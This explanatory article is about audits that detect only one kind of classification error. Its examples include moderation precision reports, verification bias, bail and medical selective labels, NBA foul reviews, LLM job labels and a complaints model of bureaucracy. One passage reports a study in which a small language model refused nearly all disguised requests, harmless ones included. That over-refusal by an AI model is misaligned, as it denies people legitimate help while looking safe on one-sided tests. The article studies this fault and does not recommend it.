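# One-directional auditing: checks that look for one kind of error and miss the other

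## Two kinds of error, and what a one-sided check can see

A system that sorts cases into those it acts on and those it leaves alone can go wrong in two ways. A message filter can block a harmless message or deliver a harmful one. A benefits office can turn away a person who qualifies or pay a person who does not. Many people who check such systems look for only one of these errors, some deliberately and some because of where they took their sample. A one-directional audit is a check whose design allows it to find only one of the two. A system can do well on such an audit for years while the other error becomes more common.

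Suppose a filter scans 1,000,000 messages and flags 2,000 of them. Auditors read all 2,000, judge that 1,800 are harmful, and correctly report that 90% of the flagged messages are harmful. But nobody has read the other 998,000. If 200 of those are harmful, the filter caught 1,800 of 2,000 harmful messages, or 90%. If 20,000 are harmful, it caught 1,800 of 21,800, or 8.3%. The auditors' figure is 90% in both cases, and reading the flagged messages more carefully would not show how many harmful ones the filter missed.

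### The table and the rates

A system flags a case when it acts on it and passes the case otherwise. With a message filter, every message falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the filter flagged it and what the message really was.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) | 2,000 |
| Passed | 200 or 20,000 false negatives, or misses (FN) | 997,800 or 978,000 true negatives (TN) | 998,000 |

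Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful cases that the filter flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful.

| Rate | Formula | With 200 misses | With 20,000 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 90% |
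| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.96% | 97.98% |

Precision uses only the flagged row, so the auditors could calculate it, and it doesn't change when the number of misses does. Calculating recall requires the number of misses, so somebody has to check passed messages.

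The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The same 200 mistakes make up 10% of the flags but 0.02% of the harmless messages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, and that less than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content users produced was removed by mistake. Both figures cover only wrongful removals, not content that the company failed to remove.

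Accuracy, the share of all cases sorted correctly, is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate, because about 94% of the comments were not toxic.

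Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the base rate as well as on the filter. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With 200 misses in the example, r is 90%, f is 0.02% and b is 0.2%, and the formula again gives a precision of 90%. If harmful messages become ten times rarer and the filter doesn't change, it catches 180 harmful messages instead of 1,800 but still raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to about 47%. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a change in precision alone whether the filter got better or worse.

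Most automated filters score each case and flag those that score above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer cases, so recall can only fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises because the cases still flagged are the ones with the highest scores. Suppose the operator of the example filter, which starts with 200 misses, raises the threshold until the filter flags only 500 messages, 495 of them harmful. Precision rises from 90% to 99% while recall falls from 90% to just under 25%, but anyone who audits only the flagged messages will record an improvement. Wei and colleagues describe the threshold as a deliberate setting that platforms leave implicit, and they argue that a duty to report precision and recall together would reveal its effects.

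### Audits of flagged content in practice

The audit in the example resembles what large platforms do. Meta's methods page, *Precision*, describes reviewers who sample content that Meta acted on and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta calls this figure "a measure of over-enforcement", which fairly describes what it can measure.

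Meta also checks for violations it missed, but it counts views rather than posts. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers sample views of content, including content the company never acted on, and estimate what share of those views were of violating material. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, the share was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This figure can't be combined with precision to calculate recall, because a removed post counts once towards precision however many people saw it, while a violating post adds to prevalence each time someone views it, even if Meta takes it down an hour later.

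Precision is the more common figure partly because it is easier to estimate. Wei and colleagues explain that reviewers label a random sample of what the system removed, and the statistics are simple. To estimate recall, reviewers have to search through what is still up, where perhaps one item in 1,000 is a violation that the system missed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three researchers at Meta, likewise treats precision, estimated from a sample of enforcement decisions, as the typical quality figure, and states that measuring recall requires finding violations among the items left up.

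The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". The wording is odd, since recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports under the new template, which cover eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. Every platform reported precision between 0.86 and 0.998. Recall varied much more, with 0.99 at X, 0.73 at Instagram, 0.52 at Facebook, and 0.0015 for user content at YouTube. Taken at face value, the YouTube figure means that its automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items,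 yet YouTube also reported an accuracy of 98.9%.

Ranking the platforms on these numbers would be rash. Each company calculated its own, and as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the rules do not specify what "accuracy" should be computed from, so some of the spread may come from differences in method. But the precision column alone would not have shown the spread at all.

### What counts as a flag

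The names of the errors depend on which act counts as flagging, and that is a convention. If a benefits office treats a denial as the flag, a false positive is an eligible person who gets nothing. If it treats a payment as the flag, a false positive is an ineligible person who gets money. Changing the convention swaps the labels without changing the applicants or the decisions. "Positive" means only that a case was flagged, not that it was approved.

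| Setting | The system flags a case when it | False positive | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model answering requests | refuses the request | it refuses a harmless request (over-refusal) | it answers a harmful request (under-refusal) |
| Safety filter | blocks the message | it blocks a harmless message | it lets a harmful message through |
| Benefit programme | denies the benefit | it denies an eligible applicant | it pays an ineligible applicant |
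| Health screening | recalls the patient for more tests | it recalls a healthy person | it clears a person who has the disease |
| Protected list | puts the place on the list | it lists a place that does not belong (over-inclusion) | it leaves out a place that does belong (omission) |

The two errors usually affect different people. In content moderation, Wei and colleagues link each false positive to the freedom of expression of the person whose post is removed, and each miss to the right to non-discrimination of the people a hateful post targets. One error may well do more harm than the other, and an auditor may have good reason to search harder for it, but that judgement about harm does not show how common the other error is.

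### The two forms of one-directional audit

Each row and each column of the two-by-two table contains exactly one kind of error, so an auditor who draws cases from only one row or column can find only that kind.

An auditor who reviews only flagged cases, as in the million-message example, can find false positives but not misses. The same is true of a tester who sends a system only harmless cases and counts how many it flags. An auditor who reads only passed cases, or a tester who sends only harmful cases and counts how many get through, can find only misses.

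A good result on either check guarantees little, as two extreme systems show. A system that flags nothing produces no false positives, so it passes any check that looks only for those. Its precision is technically undefined (zero divided by zero), but an auditor of its flagged cases will find no mistakes. A system that flags everything has a recall of 100% and passes any check that looks only for misses. On the million messages, 2,000 of them harmful, it would also block the 998,000 harmless ones, and its precision would be the base rate of 0.2%.

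Hardly anyone would deploy either system on purpose. But they are the two ends of the threshold's range, and an operator judged only by a one-directional audit gets credit whenever they move the threshold towards one of them.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits of AI agents, scoring each audit by the probability that it surfaces and reports a fault that really occurred. The paper concedes that the model has no term for false alarms, and that an instrument can maximize its score "by flagging everything". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an actual language model. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, they disguised requests by swapping letters for look-alike characters and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, so on disguised text its refusals carried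 no information about harm. A test that sent only the harmful requests would have recorded a 99% refusal rate and missed the refusals of harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators who measure refusal or toxicity alone have trouble telling a well-calibrated model from one that is safe because it refuses too much.

Examples from the flag-nothing end are less stark, because no platform has stopped moderating. Meta's *False Positive Volume* is a count of wrongful removals, which the company derives from precision and the number of items it acted on. If precision holds steady, the count rises and falls with the number of removals, so removing far less content will reduce wrongful removals even if nobody's judgement has improved. The trade outlet Social Media Today raised this point after Meta reported progress in making fewer mistakes in the third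 quarter of 2025, and noted that the company's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. The count doesn't measure whether more bullying got through. Prevalence is a closer measure, and Meta reported a rise in it for bullying and harassment on Facebook that quarter, but attributed the rise largely to changes in how it trains reviewers and labels samples.

Few audits become one-directional because somebody decided to hide an error. It happens through ordinary choices about procedure:

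- Reviewers may open only the flagged cases, or follow up the passed ones less thoroughly, which also distorts any recall figure they calculate from the cases they checked.
- Complaints reach an organisation through particular channels, and on a platform, as Agarwal and colleagues set out, successful appeals expose wrongful removals while confirmed user reports expose misses, so a body that hears only appeals learns about only one of them.
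- A government that penalises an agency for wrongful payments and never for wrongful denials gives its staff a reason to hunt for the payments.
- The designers of a test choose what to send, and a set made up entirely of harmful prompts cannot reveal over-refusal.
- Graders who recheck only the answers they marked wrong will correct marks that were too harsh and leave the ones that were too generous.

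## Why reviewing only flagged cases hides the misses

Many organisations check their filters in much the same way. The filter flags a message, the message joins a queue, and a reviewer confirms the flag or overturns it. Somebody then reports the share of flags confirmed, which is the filter's precision, as its accuracy. Take the million-message example again, this time with 1,200 misses. Once the reviewers have finished their queue, they know this much:

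| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Passed | ? | ? | 998,000 |
| Total | ? | ? | 1,000,000 |

The operator knows how many messages the filter passed but not how many of them were harmful, so the total numbers of harmful and harmless messages are also unknown. Precision can be calculated from the top row alone, but recall, the false-positive rate, the base rate and accuracy each depend on counts that nobody has collected. Recall could be anything from 0.18%, if every passed message was harmful, to 100%, if none was. The lower figure is implausible, but the cases in the queue can't rule it out.

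### How partial checking inflates recall

Suppose the reviewers do read some of the passed messages. They read every flagged message and a random fraction f of the passed ones, put everything they have read into one pool, and calculate recall from the pool. All of the caught messages are in it, but on average only f of the misses are. So

apparent recall = TP / (TP + f·FN).

With 1,800 caught, 1,200 missed and f = 0.1, the reviewers find 120 misses and report a recall of 1,800/1,920, or 93.75%, when the true recall is 60%. Pooling also inflates the false-positive rate, because most of the harmless messages are missing from the pool too. The reviewers calculate FP / (FP + f·TN) and get 0.2%, about ten times the true rate of 0.02%.

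Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises when people check flagged cases against the truth more often than passed ones and then treat the checked cases as typical of all cases.

| Share of passed messages read | Misses found | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 12 | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 120 | 93.75% | 0.20% |
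| 50% | 600 | 75% | 0.04% |
| All | 1,200 | 60% | 0.02% |

A filter's recall appears higher when reviewers read fewer of the messages it passed. An operator who cuts review of passed messages from 10% to 1% will see measured recall rise by more than five points, even though the filter hasn't changed.

If the reviewers also read only a fraction g of the flagged messages, apparent recall becomes g·TP / (g·TP + f·FN). The bias depends on f and g only through their ratio, and it disappears when they are equal, as in a simple random sample of all messages. Unequal checking usually doesn't bias precision. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a methods article in a BMJ journal, explains that a test's predictive values (precision, and the share of passed cases that were passed correctly) stay unbiased if the test result alone determines which patients doctors check. If doctors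 also act on other information about the patient, the predictive values become biased too.

A related problem arises when every case is checked but the checks differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for flagged patients than for passed ones makes the test being evaluated appear to produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Its example is a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism that included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans. The investigators checked 57 of them with angiography, the gold standard, and applied a different standard to the other 74.

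### Correcting the figure by weighting

Reviewers who know how they drew their sample can correct the bias. If they read one in ten passed messages, each miss they find stands for about ten, so they count it ten times. The 120 misses become 1,200, and recall is 60%. The same weighting brings the false-positive rate back to 0.02%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. Their method, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, takes the proportions with and without the disease among the patients whom doctors checked and uses them to estimate the numbers among the rest. Write F for the number of flagged cases and P for the number passed, p for the share of checked flagged cases that were harmful and q for the share of checked passed cases that were. Then

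corrected recall = F·p / (F·p + P·q).

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the patients who had biopsies, recall is 50/55, or 91%. But two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. Corrected recall is therefore 67/117, or 57%, and the false-positive rate falls from 42% to 9%. The scan misses many more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than the uncorrected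 figures suggest.

The correction assumes that the unverified cases are what statisticians call "missing at random". In *Bayesian ROC surface estimation under verification bias*, Zhu and Ghosal (2018) define this to mean that, given the recorded measurements, the probability that doctors verify a patient does not depend on whether the patient has the disease. The assumption holds if reviewers pick passed messages at random. It fails if they pick messages that look suspicious for reasons they never write down. Suppose they read 10% of the passed messages but, thanks to good instincts, find 360 of the 1,200 misses. Weighting each by ten gives 3,600 misses and a recall of 33%, which is now far too low. If the reviewers had recorded their reasons, a statistician could have adjusted for them.

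Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on a handful of cases. In the scan example, Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers that turn up among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans:

| Cancers found among the 40 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected recall | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

A single biopsy result can therefore move the estimate for a 500-patient study by ten points or more. Cronin and Vickers cite a published example, a 2004 study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 women had the gold-standard examination. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because no woman with a negative swab was found to have the disease. If one had been, the figure would have fallen to 70%. By contrast, a study of a heart scan with 32 confirmed misses reported 65%, and 25 or 40 misses would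 have changed that only to 68% or 62%.

An auditor who reads a few passed cases and finds no misses will still report a recall of 100% after applying the correction, the same figure as an auditor who read none. The correction removes the bias on average, but it can't show whether there are misses among the passed cases nobody read.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Weighting also requires that someone can find out the truth about both passed and flagged cases. Sometimes the decision itself makes that impossible. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The paper calls such data selectively labelled because the decisions that researchers want to evaluate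 also determine which outcomes anyone can see.

Which error stays hidden depends on the decision. If a lender's refusal is the flag, the lender can see its misses, which are the loans that default, but not its false positives, the reliable people it turned away. In medical testing, the flag is the doctor's decision to order a test, and the hidden errors are the misses, the sick patients who were never tested. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson give both as examples of human decisions that censor the data. Weighting cannot correct the figures in either case, because none of the refused applicants or untested patients were checked.

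Record-keeping can make misses even harder to find. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study medical data in which untested patients are recorded as not having the disease. A sick patient whom doctors failed to test therefore counts as a correct decision not to test, and the doctors' recall, measured against those records, would be 100%. Models trained on the records can repeat the error. Chang and Wiens note that doctors under-test and under-diagnose women for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such data might recommend testing women less often than men.

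Researchers can partly get around the problem when several people make the same kind of decision and some are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version "contraction". It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because the court knows whether they appeared. The algorithm being evaluated selects the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with the stricter judge's record. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, and it gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, also uses differences in leniency between judges.

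The problem has become more pressing as organisations consider handing such decisions to AI systems. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

### Missed fouls in basketball

Basketball refereeing has an unusually well-documented case of one-sided review. A referee flags contact as a foul by blowing the whistle and passes it by letting play continue. After close games, the NBA publishes a Last Two Minute report, in which senior officials use video to grade every call in the last two minutes and, in the 2015–16 season, in overtime. They grade a non-call only if they consider it material to the outcome of a possession. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, analysed the reports for 223 games from October 2015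 to January 2016, the only period for which they could match reports with public player-tracking data.

| | Foul | Not a foul |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle | 591 correct calls | 47 incorrect calls |
| No whistle, in the report | 170 missed calls | 1,475 correct non-calls |
| No whistle, not in the report | unknown | unknown |

Precision is easy to calculate. The referees got 591 of their 638 calls right, or about 93%. To estimate recall, Guan and Zhou start by assuming that the officials listed every missed foul. If so, the referees called 591 of 761 fouls, or 77.7%, with a 95% interval of 74.4% to 80.6%. But the league does not promise a complete list, and a missed foul that the officials judged immaterial would not appear in the report. Counting any such fouls would lower recall, so the 77.7% estimate is an upper bound. If the officials listed only a fraction k of the missed fouls, recall is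 591 / (591 + 170/k), which gives 74% when k is 80%, 68% when it is 60% and 51% when it is 30%.

The reports don't give a useful lower bound on recall, the share of fouls that referees called. The tracking data contain more than 24,000 moments in the reviewed minutes when an attacker and a defender came close together, most of them ordinary movement. Recall would be 2.4% in the absurd case where every one that drew no whistle was a foul. Under the less extreme assumption that officials listed missed fouls no more readily than harmless contacts that looked similar, Guan and Zhou's model implies that referees called about 14% of fouls and missed 14 per game. With complete listing, the same model gives 79% and 0.6 per game. Both versions predict the same numbers of listed missed calls and listed correct non-calls, so we can't use the reports to choose between them.

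The reports may not list every missed call. They list 0.76 missed calls per game for the 223 games and 1.26 for the season's other 187. The ratio of missed calls to correct calls in the reports rose after January. The officials may have begun listing more of the misses or grading more strictly, or the referees may have missed more calls. Guan and Zhou found no way to separate these explanations.

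The false-positive rate is much more certain, because the officials graded every whistle. Referees wrongly called about 0.2% of the contacts that were not fouls, and this figure hardly changes with the assumed completeness. Pooling the plays in the reports without weighting would give 47 incorrect calls out of 1,522 listed non-fouls, or 3.1%, which is the same overstatement as in the message example, but larger.

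To study which fouls referees miss, Guan and Zhou also trained a model to predict how likely a contact was to draw a call from the players' positions before the whistle. Among the listed fouls, referees had called about 60% of those with the lowest scores and about 90% of those with the highest, so the fouls they missed tended not to look like typical calls. Part of this difference is between kinds of foul, since referees call fewer of the fouls on screens (a player blocking a defender's path), and the evidence within each kind is weaker. The pattern would also be false if the officials had been much less likely to list missed fouls that looked like typical calls. To cancel the pattern, the share of missed fouls that officials listed would have to be almost four times as high for low-scoring fouls as for high-scoring ones, though a ratio of 2.25 would be enough to make the result statistically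 insignificant.

A test that used only the non-calls in the reports was less informative. The model's score could not separate the missed fouls from the correct non-calls. Its AUC was 0.47, on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. But the officials had chosen which correct non-calls to list, and if they chose contacts that looked like fouls, the comparison was biased. In one of Guan and Zhou's simulations, this kind of selection produced an AUC of 0.17 for a score that carried no information. The low AUC in the real test therefore doesn't show that the players' positions carry no information about whether a foul occurred.

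All these figures treat the league's verdict as the truth, but that verdict is itself biased. The officials mark a decision as wrong only on "clear and conclusive" video evidence, so a real foul that the cameras caught poorly is recorded as a correct non-call. Recall could be even lower if judged by the rulebook. Guan and Zhou suggest an independent video review of the contacts that the reports leave out, but they expect the reviewers to notice the same conspicuous fouls as the league did. The review would therefore lower the upper bound on recall but not determine its actual value.

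### What misses do to later research

A filter's errors matter more widely when people use its output as data. Economists now use language models to label large numbers of documents, then run statistical analyses on the labels. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows how a label that passes the usual check can still give a badly wrong answer.

To measure how much more remote jobs pay than comparable on-site ones, a researcher asked Qwen-2.5, a small open language model, whether each of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings with salaries was for a fully remote job. About 95% of the model's flags were right, judged against the text of the postings, so anyone who checked only a sample of flagged postings would have been satisfied. But employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, and the model missed 2,637 of these, or 55%.

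Farahat then treated the employers' markings as the truth and removed one kind of error at a time:

| Label used in the analysis | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' own marking | 0.150 |
| Model's label, with both kinds of error | 0.086 |
| Model's label with the false positives removed | 0.077 |
| Model's label with the misses removed | 0.153 |
| Model's label with as many misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

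A gap of 0.150 log points means remote jobs pay about 16% more, and a gap of 0.086 means they pay about 9% more. Removing every false positive made the estimate slightly worse, while removing the misses brought it back almost exactly to the benchmark.

Each miss moves a remote job from the remote group into the comparison group, so it affects both sides of the pay comparison. The misses would have mattered much less if they had been random, as the last row of the table shows, but the missed jobs paid about 8 log points more than the ones the model caught among comparable postings. The model was good at detecting remote work announced at the top of a short posting but poor at detecting a single mention in a long one, and long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the error in the pay gap came from which jobs the model missed, and a third from how many it missed.

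The employers' markings are an imperfect standard. When Farahat audited 650 postings by hand, 86% of the model's apparent false positives turned out to be remote jobs that the employer had failed to mark. About half of its apparent misses said nothing about where the work was done, so no one could have caught them from the text. The model therefore looks more accurate than the markings implied, but the estimated pay gap is wrong by either standard. Farahat's correction, which uses the hand audit instead of the employers' markings, raises the estimate from 0.086 to about 0.14. Its 95% interval, about 0.08 to 0.19, includes the uncorrected figure, so the comparison with the employers' markings is the stronger evidence that the misses caused the bias.

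A larger sample would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong number. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the postings and calculated the usual 95% confidence interval from the model's labels for each. None of the intervals contained the benchmark figure.

### When misses drive the bias and when false positives do

Misses are not always the main problem. Farahat derives a formula for how much each kind of error shrinks a measured difference between two groups. The amount depends mainly on the base rate, the number of misses per false positive, and whether the missed cases differ from the caught ones in the outcome under study.

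If errors are random, false positives alone shrink the measured difference between flagged and unflagged cases by a proportion m / (m + R), and misses alone shrink it by bm / (bm + 1 − b), where b is the base rate, m is the share of true cases that the label misses, and R is the number of misses per false positive. For example, suppose 3% of jobs are remote, the label misses half of them, and there are as many false positives as misses. False positives alone then shrink the measured pay gap by 33%, and misses alone by 1.5%. False positives have the larger effect because the flagged group is much smaller, so the same number of errors makes up a larger share of it. At this base rate, random misses would have to outnumber random false positives by more than 30 to one to shrink the gap as much.

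Misses can do more damage when the label misses a particular kind of case. If the missed remote jobs pay more than the caught ones by half of the true pay gap, and everything else stays the same, the misses shrink the measured gap by about 27%, nearly as much as the false positives do. This extra damage is roughly the miss rate times the difference between missed and caught cases, and it does not shrink as the base rate falls. False positives do less harm when they resemble true cases, as hybrid jobs resemble remote ones. In the LinkedIn data, there were between 4 and 15 misses per false positive, and the missed jobs were better paid, so the misses accounted for most of the bias at every level of remote work.

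Researchers who read only the flagged cases cannot tell which situation they are in. Farahat's example is a 2024 paper by Battaglia and colleagues, who also studied pay and remote work, using job postings from San Diego and a different AI classifier. To correct for the classifier's errors, they drew 1,000 postings at random and read the 26 it had flagged as remote, nine of which were not. This correction raised their estimate of the pay gap by 62%, but they did not check whether the classifier had missed any remote jobs among the other 974 postings. A later paper by Christensen and colleagues assumed that the classifier's miss rate equalled its false-positive rate, and doubled it as a check.

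The correction may well be adequate. Farahat calculates that if the San Diego classifier made as many misses as false positives, and made them at random, false positives would account for 97% of the bias. If the missed jobs differed in pay as they did on LinkedIn, that figure would drop to 58%. If there were also twice as many misses as false positives, the misses would account for 58%. Reading the remaining 974 postings would have given only a rough first indication, because there would be about nine misses to find if they were as numerous as the false positives.

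## Complaints and penalties that reach only one kind of error

Many organisations never sample their decisions and look into a case only when somebody complains. People complain about decisions that went against them. Applicants whom a benefits office wrongly turns away have every reason to object, but those it wrongly pays are better off keeping quiet. If a denial counts as the flag, the office will learn of its false positives but not its misses, like a platform that reviews only appeals.

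Complaints also affect officials' decisions, because officials know which mistakes people will complain about. The economist Canice Prendergast worked out the consequences in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003).

### Prendergast's model of complaints

The model has an official, an applicant and a manager. The applicant either deserves a benefit or doesn't, with equal probability, and knows which. The official examines the case and reaches the right view with probability q, which is at least one half and rises with her effort. She then grants or denies the benefit. The manager can discover the truth only by investigating, and the cost rises with the frequency of investigation. If an investigation shows that the official was wrong, the manager reverses her decision and she incurs a penalty.

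The applicant wants the benefit whether or not he deserves it. He complains after a wrongful denial, because an investigation would get him the benefit. He doesn't complain after a correct denial, because complaining takes a little effort and investigations in the model always find the truth. He also says nothing after a wrongful grant, because an investigation would take the benefit away. A complaint therefore proves that the benefit was wrongly denied, but silence could follow a correct denial, a correct grant or a wrongful grant.

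Now suppose the official believes the applicant should be denied. Let d be the probability that the manager investigates a complaint about a denial, and g the probability that the manager checks a grant that nobody has complained about.

- If she denies the benefit, she is wrong with probability 1 − q. The applicant then complains, and she pays the penalty with probability d. Her overall risk is (1 − q)d.
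- If she grants it against her own judgement, she is wrong with probability q. Nobody complains, and she pays only if the manager happens to check. Her overall risk is qg.

She will deny the benefit honestly only if

(1 − q)d ≤ qg.

The size of the penalty appears on both sides and cancels out, so a harsher penalty will not make her more honest, and only the chances of being investigated matter.

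A manager who ignored this problem would investigate each type of case in proportion to the chance of finding a mistake. In Prendergast's main example, where the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability, the manager would follow up every complaint (d = 1) and check grants with probability 1 − q. An official who is right 80% of the time then faces a 20% risk of a penalty if she denies honestly and a 16% risk (80% times 20%) if she gives in, so she gives in. Any official in this example who is less than perfectly accurate would do the same. If they all did, the office would approve everyone and receive no complaints.

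### The four distortions

The manager can restore honesty, but only by running the office in ways that look inefficient. Prendergast describes four.

The first two change the odds of an investigation. The manager leaves some complaints uninvestigated, although every one of them is justified, and checks more of the grants that nobody has complained about. Both make an honest denial relatively safer. For the same example, Prendergast's formulas give these results:

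| Official is right | Complaints investigated | Grants checked | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 79% instead of 100% | 53% instead of 40% | 66% instead of 70% |
| 70% | 89% instead of 100% | 38% instead of 30% | 63% instead of 65% |
| 80% | 95% instead of 100% | 24% instead of 20% | 59.5% instead of 60% |

The "instead of" figures are what the manager would choose if officials were honest whatever the manager did. Compared with that ideal, the manager investigates more cases overall and corrects fewer mistakes. The adjustment is largest for the least accurate officials, who have the most to fear from a complaint and are the most tempted to give in. The manager therefore ignores more complaints about them than about more accurate officials.

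The third distortion is delay. If the official takes longer over each case, she becomes more certain of her view and less worried that a complaint will prove her wrong. The manager therefore makes her wait longer than the extra information is worth.

The fourth is a bias against applicants, which follows from the first two. Ignored complaints leave wrongful denials in place, and extra checks on grants take benefits away from people who received them by mistake. In an example with 1,000 applicants, officials are right 60% of the time and make 200 wrongful denials and 200 wrongful grants. If officials were honest regardless, the manager would correct all 200 wrongful denials and 80 wrongful grants. With the adjusted odds, the manager corrects about 158 wrongful denials and 105 wrongful grants. Wrongful grants are still the more common remaining error in both cases, at 120 and 95, because nobody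 reports them.

The manager's only other option is to abolish the penalty. The official then has no reason to lie, but no reason to work hard either. In the example, Prendergast finds this the better choice if even a hard-working official would be right less than about 53% of the time.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends most on the assumption that only the applicant can complain. Prendergast acknowledges that this is sometimes unrealistic, since the victim of a crime can complain that the police failed to arrest someone. He considers the model most relevant where the people harmed by a wrongful grant don't know about it or aren't organised enough to object. For instance, taxpayers don't know which recipients of unemployment benefit don't qualify for it.

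The argument also depends on the applicant wanting the benefit whether or not he deserves it. If he wanted only what he was entitled to, he would report mistakes in either direction, and the official would have no reason to give in. But Prendergast argues that no official would then be needed, because the applicant could be trusted to choose for himself. He concludes that bureaucracies exist only where complaints are an unreliable guide, which is why they always look inefficient compared with a shop. A footnote limits this conclusion to cases where the two errors are about equally harmful. Emergency services respond to anyone who calls because ignoring a real emergency is much worse than responding to a false alarm.

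Two simplifications seem less important. The model assumes that investigations always find the truth, which rules out nuisance complaints. In practice, these would make a denial even riskier. The model also assumes that officials want to avoid investigation, but Prendergast reports that the main results hold in a version where officials care about their reputation for good judgement. Those officials have a reason to avoid investigation, because a complaint signals a probable mistake and so an investigation brings bad news on average.

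The manager must also be able to commit to a policy in advance. Once a complaint arrives, the manager knows it is justified and would rather investigate it, so a policy of ignoring some complaints works only if officials believe the manager will stick to it.

### The Los Angeles police after 1998

Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, looked for the same behaviour in the Los Angeles Police Department, which changed its complaints process twice in five years. Here an arrest is the flag. Suspects can complain about a wrongful arrest or excessive force, but they don't complain about being left alone.

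The first change came in 1998, after serious crimes by officers in an anti-gang unit came to light in the Rampart scandal. From then on, Internal Affairs automatically reviewed every complaint. The number of complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. Dismissals for misconduct rose from an average of 13 officers a year between 1992 and 1997 to 60 in 1998. Even an unfounded complaint could hurt an officer's career, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

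The second change came in November 2002, when the backlog had become unmanageable. The department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered minor or frivolous, and didn't tell the public. Upheld complaints fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006, although the public and the department still filed more than 5,000 complaints a year.

Prendergast measured police activity by arrests per recorded crime from 1997 to 2006. For all crimes, this ratio fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and had returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious offences that the FBI calls Part 1 crimes, it fell by 29% and recovered about half of the loss. Most of the drop came in 2000 or later, which Prendergast attributes to the time officers needed to see how cases under the new system ended. Officers called the new style of policing "drive and wave", meaning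 that they drove through a neighbourhood without getting out of the car.

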